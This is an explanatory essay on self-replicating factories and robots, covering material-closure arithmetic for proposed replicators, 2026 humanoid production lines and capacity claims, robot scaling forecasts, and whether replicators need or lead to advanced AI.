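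(1 − c) × M × (2ⁿ − 1)

The factory needs 4 tonnes of imports in its first year and 2,048 tonnes in its tenth, and it would need 4,096 in its eleventh. At 25 tonnes per Apollo mission, delivering the first ten years of imports would take about 160 missions.

This is still far better than landing all 102,400 tonnes from Earth, which would take more than 4,000 missions. Each imported tonne lets the factory add 1/(1 − c) tonnes, which is 10 tonnes at 90% closure, 25 at 96% and 100 at 99%. A closure of 96% might be enough for someone who only wants a large lunar base.

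The factory can keep doubling only if its deliveries double too. Suppose rockets can bring at most 100 tonnes of parts a year and nobody stockpiles them. The factory doubles every year for five years and reaches 3,200 tonnes. The next doubling requires 128 tonnes of imports, but only 100 arrive, so the factory adds 2,500 tonnes that year and each year after, and its growth is no longer exponential. After ten years it has 15,700 tonnes instead of 102,400.

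Replacing imported parts makes this worse. If they last ten years on average, a factory of 102,400 tonnes with 4% imported content needs about 410 tonnes of new ones every year just to stay the same size.

### Designs that import the hard parts

Shubov himself proposes a "guided" factory, which would make simple machines and get the most complicated ones from Earth. Astronauts would run the factory in a colony on Mercury or Mars, while people on Earth could run a lunar one by remote control. He expects colonies to make a growing share of their machinery, and eventually nearly all of it. Even for this less ambitious kind of factory, he thinks that designing the equipment for shaping and assembling parts could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years.

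The factory must also import human guidance. If a 100-tonne factory needs ten operators, a 102,400-tonne factory will need 10,240, unless each person can supervise more machines as the factory grows. Shubov accepts that the team of astronauts would need to grow with the factory.

Borgue and Hein (2020), in *Near-Term Self-replicating Probes*, designed a much smaller system, a spacecraft of about 70 kg that would copy part of itself at asteroids. A robotic arm would collect metal powder from one type of asteroid and carbon compounds from another. The probe would mix them into a sort of metal clay, print plates and brackets, and assemble them with the same arm. It would bring enough chips, sensors, solar cells, lenses and most wiring from Earth for a fixed number of copies, and replication would stop when these ran out.

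Borgue and Hein estimate that the probe could replicate about 70% of its mass, or 47 kg, with the other 23 kg coming from Earth. About 45 of the 47 kg is mining and printing equipment, which a probe needs only if it is going to replicate. High closure by mass can therefore mainly reflect a machine's ability to make its own replication equipment. They estimate that a conventional probe without that equipment would weigh 25 kg, so sending the 23 kg needed for one more copy saves only about 2 kg. They also estimate that replication would pay off in missions of more than about a dozen probes, but their cost comparison covers launches and not development.

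The Autofac proposal applies similar thinking on Earth. An Autofac would be a metal shed about a metre on each side, full of small machine tools and robot arms, with most of its software running in a distant data centre. People would give it steel and a kit of other parts, and it would build another shed. By weight, its inputs would be 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including electronics. That 2% is about a kilogram per machine. The plan ends with a billion Autofacs on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, making their own steel and electricity. They would still need a billion kits, totalling a million tonnes of electronics, wire, grinding wheels and other supplies.

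Critics of the Autofac replied that its designer had underestimated what the machine would need. They pointed out that drill bits wear out, that some tool steels need uncommon metals, and that it would require camera sensors and motor controllers it couldn't make. They also objected that manufacturers use plastics and hard carbide tools because these are cheaper overall, so a machine that avoids them to make more of itself may be a less efficient factory. The designer answered that machine tools of a century ago worked without good plastics or many alloys. That supports the claim that an Autofac could work, but it doesn't show that one could compete with an ordinary workshop.

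Another approach is to redesign the difficult parts so that a simple factory can make them. In 2017, Ellery argued in *Space Exploration Through Self-Replication Technology Compensates for Discounting in Net Present Value* that diggers, printers and assembly robots are all essentially motors under electronic control. A machine that could print motors and electronics would therefore have most of what it needed to copy itself. His group at Carleton University in Ottawa had made motors with printed cores of plastic and iron particles, and another motor with a printed frame and coils made by a photographic process. None was fully printed, and people still assembled them by hand.

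The electronics were further behind. Ellery planned to replace chips with vacuum tubes, the glass devices that early computers used, because a factory could make them from nickel, tungsten, glass and other materials available on the Moon. His group had shown that a circuit of two artificial neurons could steer a small rover around obstacles, but had not yet printed any electronics. He estimated that a working prototype of the replicator was six years away.

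### Why chips are the usual import

The table compares where each design gets its electronics and who or what would control it.

| Design | Electronics | Control |
|---|---|---|
| NASA lunar factory | A chip plant in the seed | Its own computer, or people on Earth |
| Shubov's guided factory | Presumably from Earth, with other advanced equipment | Astronauts or remote operators |
| Borgue and Hein's probe | A stock carried from Earth | Partly autonomous, partly from Earth |
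| Autofac | A kit from ordinary suppliers | AI in a data centre, with human help |
| Ellery's replicator | Vacuum tubes, not yet printed | Simple neural networks built as circuits |

Chips are an obvious import, since they weigh little and are very hard to make. Borgue and Hein point out that available machines for printing electronics weigh more than 100 kg, more than their entire probe. Copying such a machine would take a much larger mine and workshop, and those would need copying as well.

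The NASA team did include a chip plant. The appendix gives it a mass of 7 tonnes and a power draw of perhaps 20 kilowatts, but cites only a personal communication for these figures. They also date from 1980, when chips were far simpler. A modern fab is a huge building full of specialised machines from many suppliers, so 7 tonnes may not be enough today.

Importing chips may be sensible for a lunar base, but it is a much more serious problem for the idea that replicating factories could lead to advanced AI by producing more computers. A factory that imports its chips can't increase the supply of chips. Ellery's vacuum tubes might let a factory copy itself without chips, but they would not solve this problem, because a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors and nobody could replace those with glass tubes on any useful scale.

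The alternative is to replicate the fabs and their suppliers too, as in Binder's whole-economy replicator. Closure in matter and energy can then be nearly complete. But the seed is an economy rather than a 100-tonne package, and people do much of the work. How far it could grow without them depends on how much of that work robots can take over.

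## How much of the work of building robots do robots do today?

In factories that make humanoid robots, machines carry parts, wind motor coils and help drive screws, while people still do much of the assembly. Humanoids have a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and either legs or a wheeled base. Several companies set up production lines for them in 2026. At the Chinese firm UBTECH's plant, which the company describes as "robots building robots", the robots that help with assembly are mainly arms and carts, and the humanoids mostly move materials.

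### Inside the new factories

UBTECH's plant in Liuzhou, in southern China, started production on 12 September 2026. According to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026), two of UBTECH's own robot models load, stack and transport materials alongside human operators. For final assembly, Global Times' *‘Robots building robots’* lists robot arms that can safely work next to people, lifting aids, driverless vehicles and rotating worktables. The arms help workers tighten the more than 2,000 screws in each humanoid, according to the Vietnamese report *UBTECH mở nhà máy, cứ 10 phút ra một robot hình người*. The plant relies on other Chinese manufacturers for parts. A UBTECH vice-president told Global Times that it would be extremely difficult to mass-produce complex components at a competitive cost without them.

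XPeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars, launched a production line for its IRON humanoid the same month. Xinhua's *XPeng starts humanoid robot production line, targets mass production by year-end* (2026) reports the company's claim that machines carry out more than 80% of the line's core manufacturing processes. This figure is hard to interpret without a list of the processes. The remaining ones could still take up most of the labour, and the figure leaves out any parts that suppliers make. An IRON walked off the line by itself at the launch, but XPeng plans to use the first ones to greet customers in its showrooms, and to carry out inspections and handle small items in its industrial parks, rather than to build more IRONs.

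The American company 1X makes more of its own parts than most robot makers. In April 2026, it opened a factory in Hayward, California, to build NEO, a home robot. 1X (2026) says that it makes the motors, batteries, sensors and transmissions itself, and that fully automated lines wind the copper coils for the motors. It buys NEO's main processor from Nvidia. The company's video of the factory shows many people. The Los Angeles Times' *Robotics startup plans to build 10,000 home robots in California* (2026) reported that no NEOs were helping to build NEOs, although the founder said that having them do so was the long-term goal.

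1X's NEO factory had more than 200 employees when it opened. If 200 people each work 2,000 hours a year and the factory reaches its capacity of 10,000 robots a year, each NEO will take about 40 hours of staff time, not counting suppliers' labour.

Tesla started making its Optimus humanoid in Fremont, California, in October 2026. The robot has about 10,000 parts, according to 易 (2026), *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*. Three outside manufacturers, Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua, will supply components in volume, according to Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*. Tesla also needs rare-earth magnets from China, and *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) lists limits on their supply as one of the project's unsolved problems. The first robots will practise tasks to generate training data before Tesla gives them productive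 jobs in its own factories, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026).

A robot from the American company Figure is a better example of a humanoid doing production work. BMW says the robot placed sheet-metal parts for welding at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Over ten months, it helped produce more than 30,000 cars. Engadget's *XPENG's Iron humanoid robot walked out immediately after being assembled* points out that this was one specific, repetitive task. The robot was useful, but it did only a tiny part of the work of making a car.

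### Capacity and output

Most of the large numbers in these announcements are what a production line could make at full speed. Actual output is much lower or unknown.

| Company | Advertised rate | Reported production or sales |
|---|---|---|
| UBTECH | 10,000 a year at Liuzhou | 921 full-size humanoids sold in the first half of 2026, before the plant opened |
| XPeng | One every 2.5 minutes at full capacity | None disclosed; mass production due to start in January 2027 |
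| 1X | 10,000 a year at Hayward | None disclosed at the opening; first robots went to its own labs and home tests |
| Tesla | 1 million a year at Fremont | None disclosed |
| Figure | One an hour, in a demonstration | Over 350 of its newest model by April 2026 |

UBTECH also advertises one robot every ten minutes. At that speed, 10,000 robots would take about 1,670 hours, or about 210 eight-hour shifts, which is consistent with a capacity of 10,000 a year. But the line could have assembled all 921 full-size humanoids UBTECH sold in the first half of the year in about 19 shifts, so orders may limit production more than the equipment does. In October, UBTECH announced a joint venture that aims to sell at least 10,000 humanoids by 2030, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot upstart sets goal of selling at least 10,000 humanoid robots* (2026). That is one year's capacity spread over about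 four years, although UBTECH has other customers.

XPeng had planned to begin mass production by the end of 2026. *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November the company gave January 2027 as the start date. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said Fremont would need "a year, maybe longer" to reach its full rate, according to *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026).

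Some companies make humanoids in the thousands. AgiBot, based in Shanghai, had made 20,000 by September 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*. But few humanoids work in manufacturing. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) cites the market analysts Counterpoint Research, who found that demand came mainly from services such as shops, amusement parks and public transport. Most uses in factories and warehouses were still experimental.

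### How fast could people scale up production?

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, companies would want huge numbers of them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates how quickly manufacturers could respond. It starts from production in 2025 and assumes that demand surges at the end of 2027. The last two columns show the yearly production rate that manufacturers might reach by the end of 2030.

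| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 | Clearly achievable by end of 2030 | Plausible, but harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | – | – |
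| Robot arms | 570,000 | 98 months | – | – |

Growth has been slowest for robot arms, which already do much of the automated work in factories, though it may have sped up since. China alone made 635,056 industrial robots in the first seven months of 2026, 28.5% more than a year earlier, according to official figures in Global Times. That is more than Denain and Rivière's figure for the whole world in 2025, so the Chinese category is probably broader.

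Annual humanoid numbers are growing fast, but from almost nothing. If the trend continued to 2031, it would reach about 75 million humanoids a year, though Denain and Rivière consider this extrapolation much more speculative than their others. Most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing, and that demand may not last.

The growth continued through most of 2026. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid shipments in the first nine months, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matched the third, the year's total would be around 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 estimate, equivalent to doubling roughly every seven months. The comparison is loose because definitions of a humanoid vary. UBTECH reported selling 16,123 humanoids in the first half of the year, but only 921 were full-size.

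Denain and Rivière looked at wars to see how much a surge in demand could speed up production growth. They compared the factor by which production grew each year before and after each demand shock.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× |
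| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1× | 4.65× |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1× | 1.7× |

In the wartime cases judged most comparable, the shock multiplied the growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Production of four-legged robots doubles every ten months, which is about 2.3-fold growth a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.2- to 5.1-fold growth a year, or a doubling every five to seven months. Growth could be faster than this because robots that replaced much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than tanks, or slower because wartime governments could order car factories to switch products.

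This method gives 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The lower figures in the table account for delays from building new factories and from scarce parts.

Building a new factory takes six to nine months in China if budget is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from breaking ground to trial production in eight months. Converting an existing car plant in the West can take six to ten months. Tesla's Fremont plant was slightly quicker. The last cars left the old line in early May, and Optimus production had begun by late October, though only at a low rate.

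The scarcest parts are precision reducers, gear units between a motor and a joint that trade speed for force so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. In Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid, the large joints need six planetary reducers. Manufacturers make about 3 million of these a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. Each robot also needs four cycloidal reducers, and annual production of 2 million sets the same limit. Tesla's planned million Optimus robots a year would need twice the current output of both types if they used the same mix of parts.

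More complex hands would make the shortage worse. Denain and Rivière report that each Optimus hand has about 50 actuators, the motorised units that move its joints. If every actuator needed a strain wave gear, the compact type of reducer that suits fingers, today's output of 12 million a year would be enough for the hands of only 120,000 robots. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and manufacturers don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output could quadruple by 2030 on current plans, and grow 10- to 30-fold after a surge in demand.

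All these estimates assume that people build and run the factories. Denain and Rivière mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots, which they expect to shorten the timelines once the first few waves of capable robots are at work. By their figures, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 40,000 construction workers and then 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. These numbers are small for such a large industry, which suggests that replacing the assembly workers with robots would not by itself speed up growth very much, and that robots would make a bigger difference by building factories faster and producing more of the scarce components.

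### Humanoids or simple machines?

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks humanoids are the wrong machines for mass production. In *Toward deep automation*, he argues that factories get their speed from long chains of simple devices that each repeat one motion.

Drexler's example is a product that takes 1,000 motions to make. If each motion takes a second, a general-purpose robot that performs all of them finishes one product every 1,000 seconds, so 1,000 such robots finish one per second. A line of 1,000 single-motion devices, each passing the product to the next, would also finish one per second at that speed. But Drexler supposes that a simple device works ten times as fast as a robot and costs a hundredth as much. The line then makes ten times as many products for 1% of the cost, or 1,000 times the output for the same money.

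The factors of ten and a hundred are illustrative, and the factor of a hundred may be shrinking. Drexler cites a robot hand that cost €110,000 in 2022, including installation and support. 1X has since offered NEO, a complete humanoid robot, for $20,000, although its hands may be far less capable. A simple device would have to cost $200 to be a hundredth of that price.

The advantage of a specialised line also depends on volume. On Drexler's numbers, the line costs as much as ten robots, and ten robots could make 864 products a day. A factory that needed fewer than that would do better with robots, or with people, even before counting the cost of designing the line. UBTECH's plant would make about 48 humanoids in an eight-hour shift, which may be why it uses movable equipment that can switch between models instead of a fixed line. Tesla is still changing parts of Optimus's design, and each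 change could mean rebuilding some of the devices on a specialised line.

Drexler argues that AI will make specialised machines much cheaper to design. Computer-controlled machine tools and 3D printers can already make one-off parts with little labour once someone has programmed them, and AI could take over both the design and the programming. Assembling the resulting machines would still need something like human adaptability. He considers this assembly one of the hardest jobs to automate but one of the least important, because it is rarely needed.

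Production lines would have to be built much more often in an economy that was copying itself. A factory that runs for 20 years needs its line built once, but if the number of factories doubles every year, somebody has to build as many new lines each year as already exist. Drexler partly anticipates this, writing that if production had to grow enormously, it would become practical to mass-produce the production machines too, with human labour where necessary.

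The main argument for humanoids is that people designed today's workplaces for human bodies. A robot of the right shape can use the same aisles, shelves and tools, so the owner doesn't have to rebuild the plant. Drexler accepts this for places where the work is varied, and calls humanoids a "retrofit" for the jobs that simpler machines don't do yet. Figure's work at BMW fits that description. A new factory needs a retrofit less, since engineers can design the building and the machines together. Humanoids might therefore matter most early on, when robots are taking over work in existing plants, and less once they are building new ones.

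### Hands and touch

Many of the factory jobs that people still do require dexterity. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, argued in 2025 that humanoid robots would not learn dexterity by watching videos of people at work, because video doesn't record touch. A video of someone picking up a small screw shows the fingers moving but not the sensation that guides them.

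Tesla's experience supports part of this. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that an Optimus engineer on Tesla's October earnings call named the hand as one of the hardest pieces of hardware. Musk explained that the fingers have to be soft enough for delicate objects but must also survive constant wear without healing as human skin does. Tesla is still working on the AI as well, and plans to have 10,000 to 20,000 robots practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. If their hands have good enough sensors, this could supply some of the touch data that Brooks says is missing.

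Other companies are more optimistic. AgiLink, a spin-off from AgiBot, has made over 15,000 robot hands, and its latest model senses touch across its whole surface, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*. AgiLink's chief executive says these hands have reached a "tipping point" for use across industry, but he has a commercial interest in saying so, and sales figures don't show how well the hands work or how long they last. A hand can also have excellent sensors but software that uses them poorly.

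Robots may not need human-like hands for much of this work. Denain and Rivière note that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers, and that warehouse work and light manufacturing don't require full dexterity. A gripper can move boxes or hold a metal sheet for welding. The disagreement matters more for jobs such as fitting wires inside a robot's arm or finding out why a joint has jammed, which are much more likely to need touch.

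### Wear and repair

Musk also said Tesla had to make sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use. He expects to solve the problems with the robot's AI, mechanical design and reliability by around the end of 2027, and to start delivering robots to outside customers then.

A robot's lifetime limits how many a factory can keep in service. If a plant makes 10,000 robots a year and each lasts a month, the working fleet never exceeds about 830, because at that point every new robot replaces one that has worn out. With a lifetime of one year, the limit is 10,000, and with five years it is 50,000. Extending a robot's life from a month to a year therefore increases the eventual size of the fleet as much as building 11 more such factories would.

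Repairs can extend a robot's life, but somebody has to do them. UBTECH introduced a factory humanoid, the Walker S3, in late November 2026. Its arms come off quickly, and the company says that this and other features cut repair time by 76%. *Robot hình người Walker S3 thay pin trong 30 giây* says that nobody has independently checked the company's figures. The 76% figure also doesn't show how often the robot breaks down.

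Both numbers affect how much human labour a robot workforce needs. Suppose that 1,000 robots work around the clock and each develops a fault every 200 hours. That makes five faults an hour, so if each repair takes one technician ten hours, 50 technicians must be at work at any moment. Cutting repair time by 76% reduces this to 12, and making faults four times rarer has about the same effect. With either improvement, the number of technicians would still grow with the number of robots, like the number of operators in Shubov's guided factory, unless robots did the repairs. Repair may be harder to automate than assembly, because an assembly line presents the same task thousands of times, whereas a repairer first has to work out what has gone wrong.

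## Do self-replicating robots need advanced AI first, or could they lead to it?

A factory that copied itself without people would probably need very capable AI to run it, because tasks such as finding out why a robot's joint has jammed take judgement as well as dexterity. But in one earlier account, simple replicators would arrive long before AI, and in another, robots would gradually develop into minds.

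### The older expectation

Freitas and Merkle compared replicators with minds by how much computing and information each would need. The table gives their main estimates, from 2004.

| | Operations per second | Bits of information |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level mind | 10^13 to 10^15 | 10^13 to 10^15, at one bit per connection between brain cells |
| Replicators of all kinds | – | 10^2 to 10^12 |
| Medical nanorobots | 10^3 to 10^9 | – |

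By these figures, a mind needs at least ten times as much information as the most complex replicator, and vastly more than a simple one. Freitas and Merkle also considered a much lower estimate, that a million well-chosen bits might be enough for a true intellect. The astronomer Carl Sagan attributed this estimate to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who didn't recall making it and later guessed a few hundred megabytes. Even a million bits is at least a thousand times more than the simplest software replicators need, which is only 16 to 808 bits. Freitas and Merkle concluded that engineers would probably build basic replicators long before AI, and that the first generations of replicators would have no AI on board.

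Moravec expected robots to progress from reptile-like abilities to human reasoning in four stages, as their computers sped up from a billion instructions per second in the 2000s to three trillion in the 2030s. Along the way, they would start to learn from their own successes and failures. He thought this progression was the fastest way to solve the hardest problems, because AI programs had so far imitated only some aspects of rational thought, which he guessed was about a millionth of the whole.

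However, Moravec's robots can't follow an instruction as general as "make more robots" until the last stage, when they already have human-level competence. He therefore expected robots to lead to minds, but not by replicating themselves.

### What happened instead

AI for cognitive work has advanced much further than replicators have. Binder writes that AI systems have begun to prove long-standing open conjectures in mathematics, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Nobody has built a general-purpose replicator. But in Binder's view AGI has not arrived either, so the question of which will come first is still open.

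Freitas and Merkle were right about simple replicators. Penrose's wooden blocks copied themselves in 1957, and computer viruses of a few kilobytes have done so for decades. Their argument is much weaker for an industrial replicator. A language model with 100 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes 1.6 trillion bits, only about six times as much as the description of NASA's lunar factory. The nanorobots in the table are also a poor guide to a factory's computing needs, because they are devices such as artificial blood cells, which don't have to mine ore or repair machine tools.

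A bigger problem is that the length of a description is a poor guide to how hard it is to write. Training sets a language model's parameters automatically from examples, so nobody had to work out those 1.6 trillion bits. No similar procedure exists for designing a factory, which is why Shubov estimated that part of that job alone would take hundreds of thousands of expert-years. AI might eventually do much of this design work, which is another reason to expect it to come first.

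The forecast that early replicators would have no AI *on board* could still come true. The Autofac, for instance, would get most of its instructions from a data centre, though it would still depend on AI.

Moravec's timetable has held up less well than his explanation of why robotics is hard. By 1993, his university had built desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but its roboticists could build only a complicated, unreliable machine for moving the pieces. He reasoned that people are not very good at abstract thought because it is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, whereas animals evolved to see and move over hundreds of millions of years. This observation, now known as Moravec's paradox, suggests that machines are likely to master reasoning before housework.

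He did not foresee how much common sense AI could get from text. One of his examples was a robot that hears that the bath is running, simulates the rising water and goes to turn off the tap. He admitted that a program could get the same result from a written statement that baths overflow, but he expected a simulator built from robots' experience to cover far more cases with fewer rules. Language models later learned many such facts from people's writing rather than from robots' experience.

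### Why AI may take over cognitive work first

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note that its authors describe as rough, gives three reasons to expect AI to automate cognitive tasks before physical ones:

- The tasks are less varied, especially in key areas such as AI research.
- People have already recorded much of how they do them, in documents and meeting notes, whereas data about physical work is expensive to collect.
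- The work is entirely virtual, so AI avoids many of the complications of the real world.

Software also spreads faster than robots. A company that has trained a powerful model can run millions of copies straight away, but the inventor of a perfect humanoid would need years to make millions of them. Forethought therefore expects the industrial explosion to begin with human workers wearing cameras and microphones, so that AI could monitor their work and tell them how to do it better. Robots would gradually replace these workers, and only then could the robots replicate without people.

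Binder goes further and argues that an AI able to do every remote job could already operate a robot. This is partly true by definition, since controlling a machine from a distance is itself a remote job. He also has historical evidence that the missing part is competent control rather than better hardware. People have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s. They have also built underwater structures with remote-controlled submersibles and performed surgery through robots. Amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If a person can do skilled work through such simple hardware, an equally competent AI should be able to.

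This is good evidence that machines can do a wide range of skilled work, but not that they can do it cheaply. Binder notes that remote control was worthwhile only where a person could not be present, and someone who needs to move plutonium will accept a slow machine. *GEN-1*, an April 2026 announcement from the robotics company Generalist AI, lists some reasons for the slowness: remote operators see less well, have to cope with delays and can't feel forces. An AI on the robot would avoid most of the delay, but it would still need touch sensors for some jobs, and the robot would still wear out.

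A robot boom could still start before AGI. Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of many jobs and hire people for the rest. If a factory automated 95% of its labour, the same workforce could run 20 times as much production, and at 99% it could run 100 times as much. Robots could then add a lot to the supply of chips and power while AI was still well short of human ability. Further growth would require more workers or automation of the remaining tasks, which are likely to include unexpected repairs and other work that takes the most judgement. AI short of AGI therefore probably could not run a factory that replicated without people.

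### Could robots' experience train advanced AI?

If large numbers of robots did come first, their experience might help to create advanced AI. In *How to Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg estimates how much data they would have to collect to match what today's vision-language models, which handle both images and text, were trained on. He converts those words and images into time and gets about 100,000 years, or 876 million hours. Generalist AI had half a million hours (57 years) of physical data by April 2026. Five months earlier, the company reported that it was adding 10,000 hours a week. At that rate, collecting the rest would take about 1,700 years, although collection was speeding up.

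Robots could close the gap much faster. If 100,000 of them worked around the clock for a year, they would record 100,000 years of experience. Goldberg recommends using conventional engineering to make robots that are profitable now, so that companies buy them and the robots gather data as they work. Better data would improve the robots, and companies would buy more. On Denain and Rivière's estimates, ordinary factories could make enough robots for this by 2030, so the robots would not have to build copies of themselves.

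The 100,000 years are only a rough target, because an hour of handling objects may teach a model more or less than an hour of reading. Robot models have already improved a great deal with far less. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model that learned from recordings of people using hand-held grippers, and then from a smaller set of robot data. Xiaomi's researchers tested versions of it on four household tasks, such as packing a bag and putting away shoes, in rooms that it had not seen before:

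| Hours of gripper recordings | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 69% |
| 20,000 | 75% |

The last doubling of the data added six percentage points. If each further doubling did the same, the model would reach 99% after four more, at 320,000 hours. It would probably need more data, because the gains were getting smaller.

Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction*, from November 2025, fits a formula to this kind of improvement. With D units of training data, the model's error in predicting the next action is

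L(D) = (D_c/D)^α

where D_c and α are constants that depend on the task. If α were 0.1, for example, doubling the data would reduce the error by about 7%, and halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data. The improvement is predictable but can be very expensive.

Generalist AI claims that its later model, GEN-1, succeeds 99% of the time at several simple tasks, such as folding boxes and packing phones, after about one hour of robot data for each. Its previous model averaged 64%, and models without the general training averaged 19%. These are the company's own results, and it says that other tasks did not reach 99%. Even a 99% success rate may be too low for a factory, because a robot that failed at one screw in a hundred would get about 20 wrong in each UBTECH humanoid.

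More robots don't necessarily provide more useful data. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, warns that robot recordings are so alike that much of a dataset may be repetition. It also cites an experiment in which success kept rising as robots saw more environments and objects, but levelled off with more demonstrations of the same thing. Self-replicating factories would be a poor source of varied data, since identical robots would be doing identical jobs at identical sites. A model would probably learn more about the world from a thousand robots in a thousand different homes. But factory work also demands precision, which *The Curse of Precision* (2026) treats as a largely separate problem, one that most research on scaling up robot data has neglected.

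*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested whether a larger fleet helps, using up to 96 robots. In the new method, robots attempted a task and learned only from whether each attempt succeeded. Success generally rose with fleet size on all five tasks, although small fleets sometimes made the model worse than it was at the start. An older method that needs human corrections levelled off on two tasks and got worse on a third, assembling a stool. The two methods started from different models, so the comparison is not exact. Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets had more data in total. The experiment therefore supports collecting more experience, but a small fleet running for longer might have done as well.

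There is much less evidence that robot data improves AI at anything other than controlling robots. Generalist AI believes that machines must experience the physical world before "all the knowledge on Wikipedia can finally make sense", but its tests involve boxes and phones, not mathematics or law. Xiaomi's model is clearer evidence that AI has helped robotics. The researchers built it on an existing vision-language model and used another to label over 100,000 hours of recordings in about two weeks. They also kept mixing images and text into its training to preserve its existing abilities, which suggests they worried that physical data would erode them.

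Most of the data in these projects comes from people rather than robots. Xiaomi's came mainly from people using hand-held grippers, and Generalist AI trained GEN-1's base model entirely on data from devices that people wore. So even if advanced AI needed physical experience, companies could get a lot of it by paying people to wear sensors.

### Could intelligence evolve among replicators?

Life on Earth is the one known case of replicators leading to intelligence. Freitas and Merkle estimate that the first replicators appeared perhaps 0.8 billion years after Earth formed, and that human-level intelligence took another 3.5 to 3.85 billion years. This suggests that replication alone makes intelligence neither quick nor likely, since bacteria have been copying themselves for most of that time without becoming intelligent. Evolution had no goal, though, so its timeline doesn't show how long machines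 would take.

Factories would also evolve slowly because each generation takes so long. Some bacteria double within hours. Forethought estimates that fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks, whereas Binder's automated economy would take roughly a year. Factories that copied themselves once a year would need nearly three thousand years to go through as many generations as a bacterium that divides every three hours does in one year.

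Selection would favour whatever helped a factory to copy itself. A factory with extra computers would have to build and power them, so a simpler factory would multiply faster unless the added intelligence saved more resources than the computers used. The parasites in Tierra, for example, did well by becoming simpler. Intelligence might help where materials were scarce or the surroundings kept changing, but it would give little advantage at a site with plenty of ore and sunlight. The owners would also have good reason to prevent mutations, since most mutations would break the machines.

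Engineers can speed up evolution by running it in software. In evolutionary robotics, a program makes random changes to robot bodies or controllers and keeps the versions that perform best. Moravec thought that testing large numbers of rough designs on real robots would be slow and dangerous, and recommended screening them in simulation first. A computer search of this general kind produced the C-shaped xenobots. But with simulation, nearly all the testing happens on a computer, so physical replicators would add little beyond a check that the simulation resembles the real world, and a few ordinary robots could do that.

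Designers can also make changes that natural selection can't. Moravec pointed out that radios switched from vacuum tubes to transistors while keeping the same basic circuit design, whereas an animal species could not suddenly switch to an iron skeleton. He expected intelligent machines to rebuild themselves far more than they reproduced. Anyone able to build replicators would have faster ways to improve them than evolution, so evolution among replicators is the least promising of the routes from robots to AI.

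### When could AI do without people?

The order matters less to someone who wants to know when AI and robots together could do without human labour, which is when Cotra would call AI self-sufficient. Her definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI can do. If people still ran the power stations and suddenly died, an AI capable of running them through robots might not be able to build the robots before the power failed. Cotra considers this dependence an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate their operations quickly once they can, probably within a couple of years, and thinks anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

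In their debate, Cotra and Lee gave very different forecasts.

| | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| When AI becomes self-sufficient | More likely than not within 10 years | Less than a 10% chance within 20 years; median of 50 years; 10–20% chance of never |
| Main obstacle for robots | Probably their AI | Hands, durability and the cost of repairs |
| What would suggest a later date | No progress in general-purpose robotics; little new automation in the production of chips and power | Robotics improves but companies make few humanoids |
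| What would suggest an earlier date | Better hands, rising humanoid production and fewer jobs that need people | Rapid growth in cheap, reliable humanoids, even with poor hands |

Cotra compares humanoid robots to self-driving cars, whose main problem, she thinks, was the software. She argues that many robot bodies may already be available once the AI is good enough. Her forecast assumes that companies will automate physical and cognitive work in parallel, while AI becomes much better at learning unfamiliar tasks by trial and error. She also finds it hard to give a very low probability to AI skipping conventional robots and going straight to self-copying microscopic machines.

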